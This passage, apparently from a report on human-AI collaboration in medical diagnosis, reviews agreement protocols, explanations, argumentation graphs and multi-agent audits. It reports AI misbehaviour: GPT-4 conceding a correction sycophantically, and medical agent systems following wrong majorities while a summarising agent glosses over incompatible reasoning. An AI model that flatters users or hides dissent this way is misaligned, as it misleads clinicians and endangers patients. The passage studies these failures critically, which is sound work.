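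*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result without assuming a shared prior or perfect use of Bayes' rule. Its motivating example is a doctor who notices things that are hard to enter into a model, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model outputs a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they alternate until the two numbers are close enough. They then learn the outcome and move on to the next case.

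Both sides must be calibrated in a particular way, which Collina and colleagues call conversation calibration. Take all the cases in which the doctor has just said 30% and the agent answers 60%. About 60% of those patients should have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round of the conversation, and the doctor's replies must meet the same test. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which ignores what the other side has just said. It is much easier than perfect reasoning, because only the latest two numbers matter and not the whole conversation. (In the full definition, the other side's numbers fall into ranges and small errors are allowed.)

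Conversation calibration makes disagreement useful. Suppose the agent says 40% and the doctor replies 60%. If the doctor is conversation-calibrated, 60% of such patients have the disease. The squared error of an estimate is the square of its difference from the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. It averages 0.28 for the agent's estimate and 0.24 for the doctor's. This drop of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two estimates. Each round in which many conversations continue therefore lowers the average error, and since that error can't fall below zero, most conversations must eventually end.

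Let ε be the gap that the two sides will accept as agreement, and δ the share of cases in which they may fail to reach it in time. Given enough cases, they agree in all but a share δ of them within

2/(ε²δ) rounds

and each round that at least a share δ of the conversations reach lowers the average squared error by about ε²δ. To come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, a pair might need up to 2,000 rounds, each lowering the error by about 0.001. (Someone who always says 50% has an error of 0.25.) This is a worst-case limit, and real conversations could be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't promise a clinic agreement in three rounds.

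If the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values. They stop when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suits doctors, who decide what to do far more often than they state a probability.

Collina and colleagues also provide an algorithm that makes any predictive model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. Nothing comparable exists for the doctor. A doctor who says 30% regardless of what the agent says will fail the calibration test if the agent's predictions are informative, because more than 30% of patients will have the disease in the cases where the agent said 80%. The low switching rates that Berger and colleagues found suggest that many people would fail this way. To improve, they would need prompt feedback, which clinics rarely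 have. Even the algorithm may need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. For predictions to agree within 20 points in 80% of cases, that is about two million, multiplied by an unknown constant.

A doctor can also pass the test by repeating the agent's number. If the agent is calibrated, the doctor's numbers are then calibrated too, and the conversation ends at once with the agent's answer. The theorem allows this because it guarantees a gain only from rounds in which the two still disagree. The agent also gives its number first in this protocol, so a clinic that wants the doctor's independent assessment would have to record it before the exchange begins.

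### Agreement that leaves knowledge unused

Suppose a patient has a disease if exactly one of two signs is present, and each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. The doctor can see only one sign, and the agent can see only the other. Whatever they see, each estimates a 50% probability of disease. They agree immediately, and repeating the estimate would never reveal anything. If either had said whether their sign was present, the other would have known the diagnosis.

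Few diseases follow this rule exactly, but one finding often changes the meaning of another. A normal heart rate is reassuring in a patient who may be bleeding, unless the patient takes a beta-blocker, a drug that keeps the heart rate down. The doctor may have measured the heart rate while only the agent has seen the prescription.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such failures are rare for perfect reasoners. In the two-sign example, if the agent's sign occurred in 45% of patients instead of 50%, a doctor who saw the other sign would say 55% and a doctor who didn't would say 45%. The agent could then tell from the number what the doctor had found. But this only works if both sides know the exact rates and report exact numbers. If the agent's sign occurred in 49% of patients, the doctor's answer would be 51% or 49%, and most doctors would call either one "about half".

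In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask when two sides can make full use of their findings while exchanging only estimates. They compare the pair's final predictions with those of the best rule in a chosen family of rules that can use both sides' findings. For example, the family might contain every scoring system that adds a fixed number of points for each finding.

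The guarantee depends on a condition called weak learning, which must hold for any mix of patients. Whenever some joint rule does better than giving every patient the average rate, a rule that uses only the doctor's findings, or only the agent's, must also beat the average rate at least slightly. The two-sign disease violates the condition because a joint rule is perfect while neither sign is any use alone. Scoring systems that add up bounded points satisfy it, because if the total score is informative, at least one side's part must be informative too.

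Each side must also learn as much as it can from its own findings. In the cases where the doctor said 30% and the agent answered 60%, for example, no rule in the agent's family, applied to the agent's findings, should have predicted the outcomes better than 60% did. The doctor must meet the same standard. If both do, and the conversations are long enough, the pair's average squared error will exceed that of the best joint rule by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

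More than one exchange is sometimes necessary. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which no formula applied to the two sides' separate best predictions can match the best joint rule, even though that rule and each side's own best rule just add up points. Combining the two sides' confidence reports only once would therefore lose information that a longer exchange could recover.

This guarantee applies to averages over many cases and, like the earlier one, requires more of a person than most can deliver. It is most useful when the two sides can't share their findings, either because the law forbids it or because one side can't interpret the other's data. This sometimes happens between a doctor and an AI, for example when the doctor feels that a patient "looks ill" but can't explain why. But one line of text is enough to report a bulging neck vein or a prescription for nitrofurantoin,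 and a language model can read it. Making the other side infer such a finding from a change in probability is slow and unreliable.

### Requirements set by the user

Agreement may be the wrong aim. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* that agreement protocols treat the two sides as equals, although the person is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI. Their method instead aims to stop the AI from talking people out of correct answers and to make it suggest correct answers they have missed.

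In each round, the person gives a short list of candidate diagnoses and a message, and the AI replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop. When the AI's list leaves out the correct diagnosis, the error is called a harm error if the person's list included it and a complementarity error if the person's list didn't.

The user decides when each requirement applies. A doctor might want the AI to keep a correct diagnosis if it is on the doctor's current list, if it has been there for two rounds in a row, or if the doctor has mentioned it at any point. The last rule protects a doctor who named the correct diagnosis and then dropped it, but it tends to make the AI's lists longer. The user also sets a target rate for each type of error.

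The AI gives every diagnosis a probability and lists those above a cutoff. Diagnoses the person has proposed have one cutoff, and the rest have another. Once the correct diagnosis in each case is known, the software adjusts both cutoffs. With a 5% target for harm errors, one error lowers the relevant cutoff 19 times as far as one error-free case raises it, so the cutoff settles only when errors occur in about 1 in 20 cases.

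Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* cases the error rate is at most

target + (1 + η)/(η*T*)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. If η is 0.05 and the target is 5%, the limit is about 26% after 100 cases and 7% after 1,000. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the person behaves, how good the AI is or which cases arrive.

It can do without them because the AI can always meet its targets by listing more diagnoses. A weak AI would list nearly everything, which would be harmless but useless. The guarantee covers the AI's list and not the doctor's final decision. The error target is also a share of all cases, so if the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis only half the time, a 5% target allows the AI to omit it in 10% of the cases where the doctor had listed it. The software also has to be given the correct diagnosis after each case.

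The researchers tested the method on medical diagnosis, with GPT-4o-mini standing in for the doctor and DeepSeek-Chat as the AI. GPT-4o-mini received an invented patient's demographic details and a few early symptoms, while DeepSeek-Chat received other evidence but not the demographics. The error rates settled near their targets. The simulated doctor abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more harm errors, and recovered more of the diagnoses it had missed when they demanded more complementarity. These results show that the software works as designed, but a physician may respond to a list quite differently from a small language model.

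In the test with real people, 50 online participants each completed 20 rounds of a non-medical task, counting shapes in a cluttered picture. They saw the picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave its own list, based on a noisy copy of the picture. The participants looked again for half a second, revised their range, saw a second list and gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the method.

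With the first version, which had a 5% target for harm errors, participants whose range had included the correct number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI kept it on the list and 35.3% of the time when the AI left it out. With the second version, which had a 30% target, participants who had missed the correct number found it 35.8% of the time when the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time when it didn't. Harder pictures may explain some of these differences, since they could have misled both the person and the AI. But participants also abandoned more correct answers with the second version than with the first, and random assignment makes it more convincing that the AI's omissions caused that difference. These comparisons show that people pay attention to what an AI leaves out, but they don't show complementary performance because they only compare versions of the method.

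### Findings that never come up

Several rounds of conversation don't ensure that the important findings come up. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the findings that every group member has point to a wrong answer, while findings scattered among individual members point to the right one. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When each member had read about only some of that candidate's strengths, few groups did, although the members still had all the information between them.

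Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose a doctor and an agent each mention a random half of their findings. A finding that both have will come up 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a finding that only one has. The gap widens in larger groups. People also tend to mention findings that support the view they started with, and a finding that others can confirm sounds more credible than one that nobody else has seen.

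The breathless woman's case could easily become a hidden profile. Suppose the doctor's notes and the agent's copy of the record both mention her breathlessness, crackles and swollen ankles. These suggest heart failure, and the doctor and the agent could discuss them at length. Only the doctor knows that she sleeps comfortably lying flat, which counts against heart failure, and only the agent has noticed the nitrofurantoin. On its own, each fact might not seem worth raising.

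The diagnosis test by Noorani and colleagues divided the evidence in a similar way, but both sides were language models, and the reported results cover their diagnoses, not which findings they mentioned. An AI agent has no reputation to protect by repeating findings that others already know, so it may be less prone to this bias than a human colleague. It could also fail in the opposite way, by listing 200 entries from the record and making the one that matters hard to find.

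### What to send in each round

The first message should contain the findings that only one side has. If both sides listed their findings when they recorded their first assessments, software can compare the lists and show only the differences. The message should also include findings that count against the sender's own diagnosis and list important checks that nobody has made. An agent that reads only the notes can easily confuse "I haven't examined her neck" with "her neck veins are normal".

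Each side then sends a revised probability for every diagnosis still under consideration, including one for "something else". In the invented case, the doctor started at 70% for heart failure and the agent at 20%. Suppose the doctor learns about the antibiotic and the normal ultrasound and decides that together they halve the odds of heart failure, from 7:3 to 7:6, or 54%. The agent learns about the neck vein and the ankles and decides that together they double the odds, from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%.

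The doctor and the agent now have the same findings, so missing information can't explain the remaining 21-point gap. They must disagree about what the findings imply or about how common heart failure is in such patients. They can find out which by giving a reason for each change to their estimates. If the doctor says, "I halved the odds because the ultrasound was normal, but it is four months old," the agent can question that specific reasoning. A side that changes its estimate without a new finding or argument should say so, because it may just be deferring to the other.

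The pair also needs to set a stopping rule before they start. Stopping when their probabilities match is a poor rule, as the two-sign disease shows. It is better to stop when neither side has a relevant finding left to share and neither estimate has moved by more than, say, five percentage points in a full round. They can stop sooner if they recommend the same next step and nothing either side still has to share is likely to change it. At 54% and 33%, the doctor and the agent might both want a new heart ultrasound and a scan of the lungs, and they would learn more from the results than from another round of discussion. A limit of about three rounds, or a few minutes in an emergency, keeps the more persistent side from winning just by persisting. None of the studies tested these limits, so a clinic should record how often later rounds change a diagnosis and whether the changes improve it.

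## Checking each other's reasoning and explaining a conclusion

In the invented case, the doctor and the agent have shared their findings, but the doctor still puts the probability of heart failure at 54% and the agent at 33%. Each can ask the other to explain their estimate. An explanation is useful if it lets the listener find a mistake, but many explanations only make the listener more confident.

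### The order of checking

The doctor and the agent can check each other with four questions. The order matters because a mistake on an early question can make the answers to later ones worthless.

1. Has the other side reported the findings correctly? The doctor opens the ultrasound report and reads the result and the date. The agent can't see the patient's neck, but it can ask how she was lying when the doctor looked, since neck veins often stand out in healthy people who are lying flat.
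2. Does each finding support the claim that rests on it? An ultrasound from four months ago supports the claim that her heart was working normally then. It is weaker evidence about today.
3. What counts against the conclusion? She sleeps comfortably lying flat, which heart failure makes less likely. Lung injury, for its part, doesn't explain her swollen ankles.
4. What would change it? Each side names a test result that would change its estimate, and by how much, before anyone orders the test. The doctor might say that a normal ultrasound today would lower heart failure from 54% to 15%.

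Discussion can't correct a misread finding unless someone rechecks the source. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a group of AI agents that examined a pathology image. One agent chose the right answer at first but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The discussion built on this error, and the agents unanimously chose a wrong answer.

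A person may also notice an agent's mistake too late. For *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians who had tried a system in which AI agents debate rare diseases. One complained that an agent had misread a test and had already made several suggestions based on the mistake by the time they noticed it. An agent could avoid this by listing the findings it will use, each with a link to its place in the record, and waiting for the doctor to confirm them before drawing conclusions.

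A physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues caught a misreported finding in this way. GPT-4 had reported that a patient had a fever, but the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C). When the physician objected that the vignette did not mention a fever, GPT-4 immediately corrected itself, writing that the patient had felt feverish but that the measured temperature was not technically a fever.

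The physician could catch this by reading the page, without being a better diagnostician than GPT-4. GPT-4's instant agreement is poor evidence that the objection was right, because a sycophantic model might also have agreed with a mistaken objection. GPT-4 also called the distinction important without naming any diagnosis that the distinction made less likely. The physician should next ask which diagnoses became less likely, or start a new session with the corrected finding. "Felt feverish, measured 99.6 °F" is a more accurate correction than "no fever", since the patient might have taken paracetamol.

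Many physicians in the trial never questioned the AI, and 17 of the 70 sent only the text that the procedure required. Fourteen of those 17 were in the second-opinion group, and all 14 still changed their answers after reading the AI's.

### Why an explanation can persuade without exposing a mistake

An explanation helps people catch mistakes only if it tends to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. If its explanations look convincing for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation leaves the probability that the answer is right at 80%. If they look convincing for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises that probability to 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 36%. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any diagnosis, so its explanations may be closer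 to the first case, where they can make a reader more confident without providing any evidence that the answer is right.

Some regulators have hoped that explanations would protect clinicians from faulty AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways). They saw two vignettes without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray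 that had most influenced the prediction.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the 73% that clinicians scored without AI. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they would have without AI.

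University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap gave a clue to this bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the model had highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut. The clinician then had to diagnose the patient without the AI's help. Even a clinician who spotted the shortcut couldn't conclude that the diagnosis was wrong, because an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia.

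Other studies of image explanations also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the image regions behind the prediction, but this last gain was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, found that participants considered the AI's predictions and explanations useful, especially when these matched their own reasoning, but that the support had little effect on how well they diagnosed. People who mostly value an explanation when it agrees with them are unlikely to use it to discover a mistake they share with the AI.

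Satisfaction and trust are therefore poor tests of an explanation. In another experiment covered by the same review, 118 non-experts gave the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction to counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. Such explanations may be useful, since they resemble the fourth question in the order of checking, but the ratings do not show that anyone caught more errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 96% to 97% of physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own lists of diagnoses. Much of that confidence was justified, since their scores rose on average, but the improvement was less widespread than the confidence.

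### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People may reasonably skip checking when it takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and checking catches half of its mistakes. A doctor would have to check 20 cases, on average, to catch one mistake. At five minutes per check, that is 100 minutes for each mistake caught, and a busy doctor may decide to trust the AI instead. If an explanation cuts each check to 30 seconds, catching a mistake takes ten minutes.

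Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, an explanation that showed the AI's route reduced over-reliance, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The researchers suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make checking easier.

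Anyone can check a proposed route against a maze, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it must be right. A heatmap on an X-ray allows no such check. It shows where the AI looked but not what it concluded from what was there, so the clinician still has to read the whole X-ray. Most diagnostic explanations fall between the two. A doctor can confirm in seconds that the record contains a prescription for nitrofurantoin, but confirming every finding would not prove that the antibiotic caused the patient's breathlessness.

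An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason for a wrong answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training trying to understand radiology reports. On tasks that both the AI and unaided people got wrong, seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong prediction moved people towards the correct answer. The researchers suggest that the explanation prompted people to reflect on their own judgement. Comparing the two answers would not have revealed these mistakes, because both were wrong.

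In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which they could check, or when its explanation contradicted itself, which gave them a reason to doubt it. A medical agent should therefore link each finding to the relevant line of the record and show any contradictions instead of leaving them out of its summary.

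Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, question the habit of treating every piece of AI information as advice to accept or reject. They observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians worked with eight kinds of AI information, including unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done, and recommended plans. These affected their reasoning in different ways, such as helping them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative. The physicians valued information that added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making. In the invented case, "the bulging neck vein is hard to reconcile with a normal heart" might therefore help the doctor more than a five-paragraph argument for lung injury.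 However, the study concerned treatment rather than diagnosis, and thinking aloud does not show whether the information makes physicians more accurate.

### Discussing a decision one dimension at a time

In the graduate-admissions experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants used sliders to rate each attribute of an applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters. They then saw the AI's ratings of the same attributes, which came from a statistical model trained on simulated applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, conducted the discussion but had to stay consistent with the statistical model.

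After each exchange, the software updated the AI's opinion with a formula:

new opinion = ((1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion)/(1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission, the person thinks they subtract 5, and *U* is 0.25. The AI lowers its estimate to +4 points if the person's argument is strong (*S* = 0.75), but only to +8.5 if it is weak (*S* = 0.25).

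GPT-3.5-turbo scored the arguments on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence, so an articulate person who was wrong could sway the AI more than an inarticulate person who was right. The formula also cannot make the AI more confident in its own view, even when the objection is bad. Thirteen of the 48 people who used the system were unsure why or how the AI had changed its opinion.

The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a US graduate programme. Each judged four applicants. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and the weight it gave each attribute, and then decided. The third group deliberated with the AI.

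| | AI with explanation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right (under-reliance) | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in under-reliance. But people who deliberated were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, so the experiment shows an advantage for deliberation over a standard explanation but no clear gain from having the AI. The over-reliance figures include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its answer.

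The AI was right in only about half of these cases because the researchers chose applications that were hard for both people and the AI. The same model was right on 80% of a broader test set. When advice is no better than chance, people lose nothing by ignoring it, so a procedure that makes them more stubborn will look good. If the error rates in the table stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, both groups would score about 67%, far below the AI alone. But the rates would probably change with a better AI, and Ma and colleagues warn against assuming their results would carry over.

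The itemised opinions did expose one questionable reason. The model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who deliberated challenged this or otherwise identified bias. A line reading "country: −4%" is much easier to interpret than a bright patch over a bone. People trusted the deliberating AI less than the one that only explained itself (4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), possibly because they had seen such flaws. People who received only the explanation were more confident than those who worked alone, but no more accurate.

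Participants who deliberated had to state an opinion on every attribute and spent about seven times as long on each decision, so the benefit may have come from slower thinking rather than the conversation. A clinic could easily test this by asking doctors to rate each finding for and against a diagnosis, first without discussion and then with it. Spending four minutes on each decision would also be hard to justify for every patient.

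### Mapping claims and attacks

Conversations can wander, and after several exchanges it may be unclear which objections anyone has answered. Argumentation frameworks keep track of this. In the simplest kind, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, the two sides draw a graph whose points are claims and whose arrows are attacks. An attack is a reason to reject another claim. Software then works out which claims survive, using three rules:

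- A claim stands if nothing attacks it, or if all its attackers have fallen.
- A claim falls if at least one attacker stands.
- A claim that the first two rules don't settle remains undecided.

Suppose the agent's graph for the breathless woman has three claims: she has heart failure, she has a lung injury, and her normal ultrasound rules out heart failure now. The heart failure and lung injury claims attack each other as competing explanations (the graph ignores the possibility that she has both). The ultrasound claim attacks the heart failure claim. The doctor then adds a finding from the patient's history, that her breathlessness began about three months after the ultrasound, which attacks the ultrasound claim.

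| Claim | Attackers | Before the doctor's addition | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure explains her breathlessness | Lung injury; ultrasound | Falls | Undecided |
| Lung injury explains her breathlessness | Heart failure | Stands | Undecided |
| The normal ultrasound rules out heart failure | Date of onset (once added) | Stands | Falls |
| Her breathlessness began after the ultrasound | None | Not in the graph | Stands |

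At first nothing attacks the ultrasound claim, so it is accepted. It defeats the heart failure claim, which was the only one attacking lung injury, so lung injury is accepted too. The doctor's finding then defeats the ultrasound claim, which leaves heart failure and lung injury attacking each other with nothing to decide between them. The finding shows that the agent's conclusion depended on an old scan, but not that the woman has heart failure. A new ultrasound would give the doctor and the agent another claim to add.

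Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that language models make this approach practical. People used to have to build the graphs by hand, but a language model can extract the claims and attacks from ordinary text. Each claim links to its source, and a separate program applies the rules, so the same graph always gives the same result. In their example, an agent recommends a drug, and a physician adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, which may reverse the recommendation. They contrast this with the usual explanation, which describes how a model reached its answer but doesn't let the person change the reasoning.

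The graph has a clear advantage over GPT-4's polite concession about the fever. Striking out a false finding automatically removes whatever depended on it, so the person can see whether the correction mattered. As long as the program, not the model, decides what remains in the graph, the model can't keep the conversation pleasant by falsely reporting that it has changed its conclusion.

The program guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the graph. If the language model leaves out the nitrofurantoin or draws an attack where none exists, the conclusion will still follow from the graph but may be wrong. The simplest graphs also treat every attack as a complete refutation, whereas a normal ultrasound usually makes heart failure less likely without ruling it out. Some newer systems give arguments numerical strengths, but someone has to justify those numbers, so the original disagreement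 over 54% and 33% becomes a disagreement over the strengths.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* proposes a research programme and includes no experiment. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions, including whether correcting a graph takes longer than working alone, whether people can find the mistakes in it, and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors than the person or the AI would make alone. They also note that current benchmarks mostly test separate steps, such as extracting arguments from text, rather than a whole exchange with a person.

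### A consensus that hides the right answer

An AI agent's conclusion may come from a discussion among several agents, as in Microsoft's MAI-DxO. A doctor who sees only a summary of that discussion can check only the reasons the summary includes.

Zhu and colleagues audited 14,400 cases from six medical systems made up only of AI agents. The cases came from collections of medical questions, some with images. A separate AI checked each step for ten types of failure. In 5.1% of cases, the final decision followed an incorrect majority even though at least one agent had the correct answer. This happened in about 4% of first attempts to combine the agents' views, and in 17% to 19% of attempts in the second and third rounds. Some of that rise probably reflects harder cases, since agents that agree early are less likely to need more rounds.

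In one example, an agent acting as a radiologist noticed that a patient's ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged. Two other agents considered them normal, and the system adopted the majority view. Because the agents disagreed about a finding, the right response was to look at the image again rather than vote.

Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In another case, three agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules to judge how far a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The summarising agent called this a difference in terminology. A doctor who read only the summary would have seen three specialists in agreement, although at least two must have used the wrong rule if only one applied.

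Later rounds tended to make the problem worse. In 98% of cases, agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. The audit also found decisions that relied on an agent's role, such as "radiologist", without checking the agent's claim, in 35% of first-round summaries and 69% of third-round ones. These percentages are approximate. Medical experts who reviewed a sample of the auditor's judgements rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six failures among the 200 cases it had passed.

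An agent that works this way should report dissent along with its conclusion. A doctor who reads "lung injury, although one of three assessments favoured heart failure because of the neck vein" knows to re-examine the neck vein, but "lung injury, after multidisciplinary review" identifies no specific finding to check. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians look at the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions before relying on such a system. They also advise comparing the reported findings with the original record before considering the conclusion.

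Few doctors would have time to read full transcripts of the agents' discussions. Seven of the eight clinicians interviewed by Kuai and colleagues thought that disagreements between agents were valuable but hard to spot. One said that a colleague who disagrees in a real meeting interrupts, whereas the agents' conflicting views sat unmarked in neighbouring paragraphs. The researchers built an interface that displays conflicts, and the evidence behind each view, as linked objects. A doctor can also pause one agent and give it a test result. In the researchers' own user study, clinicians understood the agents' reasoning better and found it less tiring to follow, but this doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

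### What a person can check when the AI is stronger

A doctor who disagrees with a stronger AI is usually wrong, as in the 100-case example. The doctor's feeling that the AI has made a mistake is therefore weak evidence, but identifying a specific error is much stronger evidence. The physician who pointed out that 99.6 °F is not a fever would have been right however capable the AI was.

Several other checks don't depend on being the better diagnostician. A doctor can open the source of each finding, compare dates, and see whether two parts of an explanation contradict each other. The doctor can also test whether a stated reason affects the answer. If the agent gives nitrofurantoin as its reason for suspecting lung injury, the doctor can delete the prescription from a copy of the record and run the agent again in a fresh session. If the probability of lung injury stays at 65%, the prescription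 did not produce that estimate, and the explanation was misleading. The doctor should run both versions a few times, since a model's answers can vary even when the record is the same.

A doctor will find it much harder to check whether the agent has weighed 50 findings correctly, or whether it has overlooked a disease the doctor has never heard of. An AI critic might help with both by listing possible faults in the diagnosis. The doctor would then judge those faults instead of the whole diagnosis, which is easier if each one refers to something the doctor can look up.

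The best evidence on checking reasoning comes from outside medicine. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked without them. The critiques could be useful even if some were wrong, because people could check each one against the text and discard the wrong ones.

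*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a critic based on GPT-4 on computer code. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The reviewers helped by rejecting false alarms, even though they could not have found most of the bugs by themselves.

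Criticisms may be harder to check in medicine. A reviewer can run code to see whether a bug is real, or read the text behind a summary, but a doctor may have to wait days for a test that confirms or refutes a criticism. The combined table in the trial by Everett and colleagues included critiques, but no group used the same system without them, so the trial cannot show whether the critiques helped anyone find a mistake.

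A clinic that wants to try an AI critic could run it in a separate session and give it both assessments without saying which came from the doctor. That would remove the most obvious opportunity for flattery and help ensure that both assessments get the same scrutiny. The critic should quote the line of the record behind each objection, and the clinic should count how many objections turn out to be correct, because doctors will soon stop reading them if most are false alarms.

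## Settling a disagreement that discussion leaves open

In the invented case, the doctor and the agent have shared their findings and reasons, but the doctor still puts the probability of heart failure at 54% and the agent puts it at 33%. More discussion is unlikely to close the gap, and the woman needs treatment. The pair needs a rule for deciding, and the clinic should choose it before anyone knows which side it will favour.

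| Rule | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides | The person knows something the AI can't take into account, such as the patient's wishes | The person overrules correct answers from a stronger AI |
| The AI decides | The AI has a much better record on this kind of case, and people rarely catch its mistakes | The patient is unlike those in the record, or the AI lacks a finding |
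| The more confident side decides | Both sides are calibrated and about equally able | A tempting wrong answer makes the mistaken side surer |
| A further test decides | A safe test can separate the diagnoses in time | No such test exists, or waiting harms the patient |
| A second person arbitrates | The arbitrator is good at the cases that divide the first two | The arbitrator has the same blind spots, or arrives too late |
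| The pair takes the safer action and leaves the question open | One action is acceptable under either diagnosis | Every option carries a serious risk, or caution turns into routine overtreatment |

Professional bodies favour the first rule. According to Axios, the American Medical Association's framework of August 2026, written with the Digital Medicine Society, includes clinical judgement among the responsibilities that physicians will keep as technology changes. Official guidance on AI often frames this as a power to overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidance rarely explains when overruling is right, so the result may depend on how much each doctor distrusts algorithms. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. A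 clinic could reduce this risk by asking doctors to name the finding that the AI missed or misread before they overrule it.

Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, defend the opposite rule. They argue that a doctor who faces a superior AI system should align with it on epistemic grounds, although they worry about what this does to patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superiority are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. The first reply is now weaker for diagnosis from written cases, where Microsoft's system scored far above generalist physicians, but the second applies however accurate the AI becomes.

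Following the more confident side would settle little here, because neither side is sure.

### A further test, or the safer action

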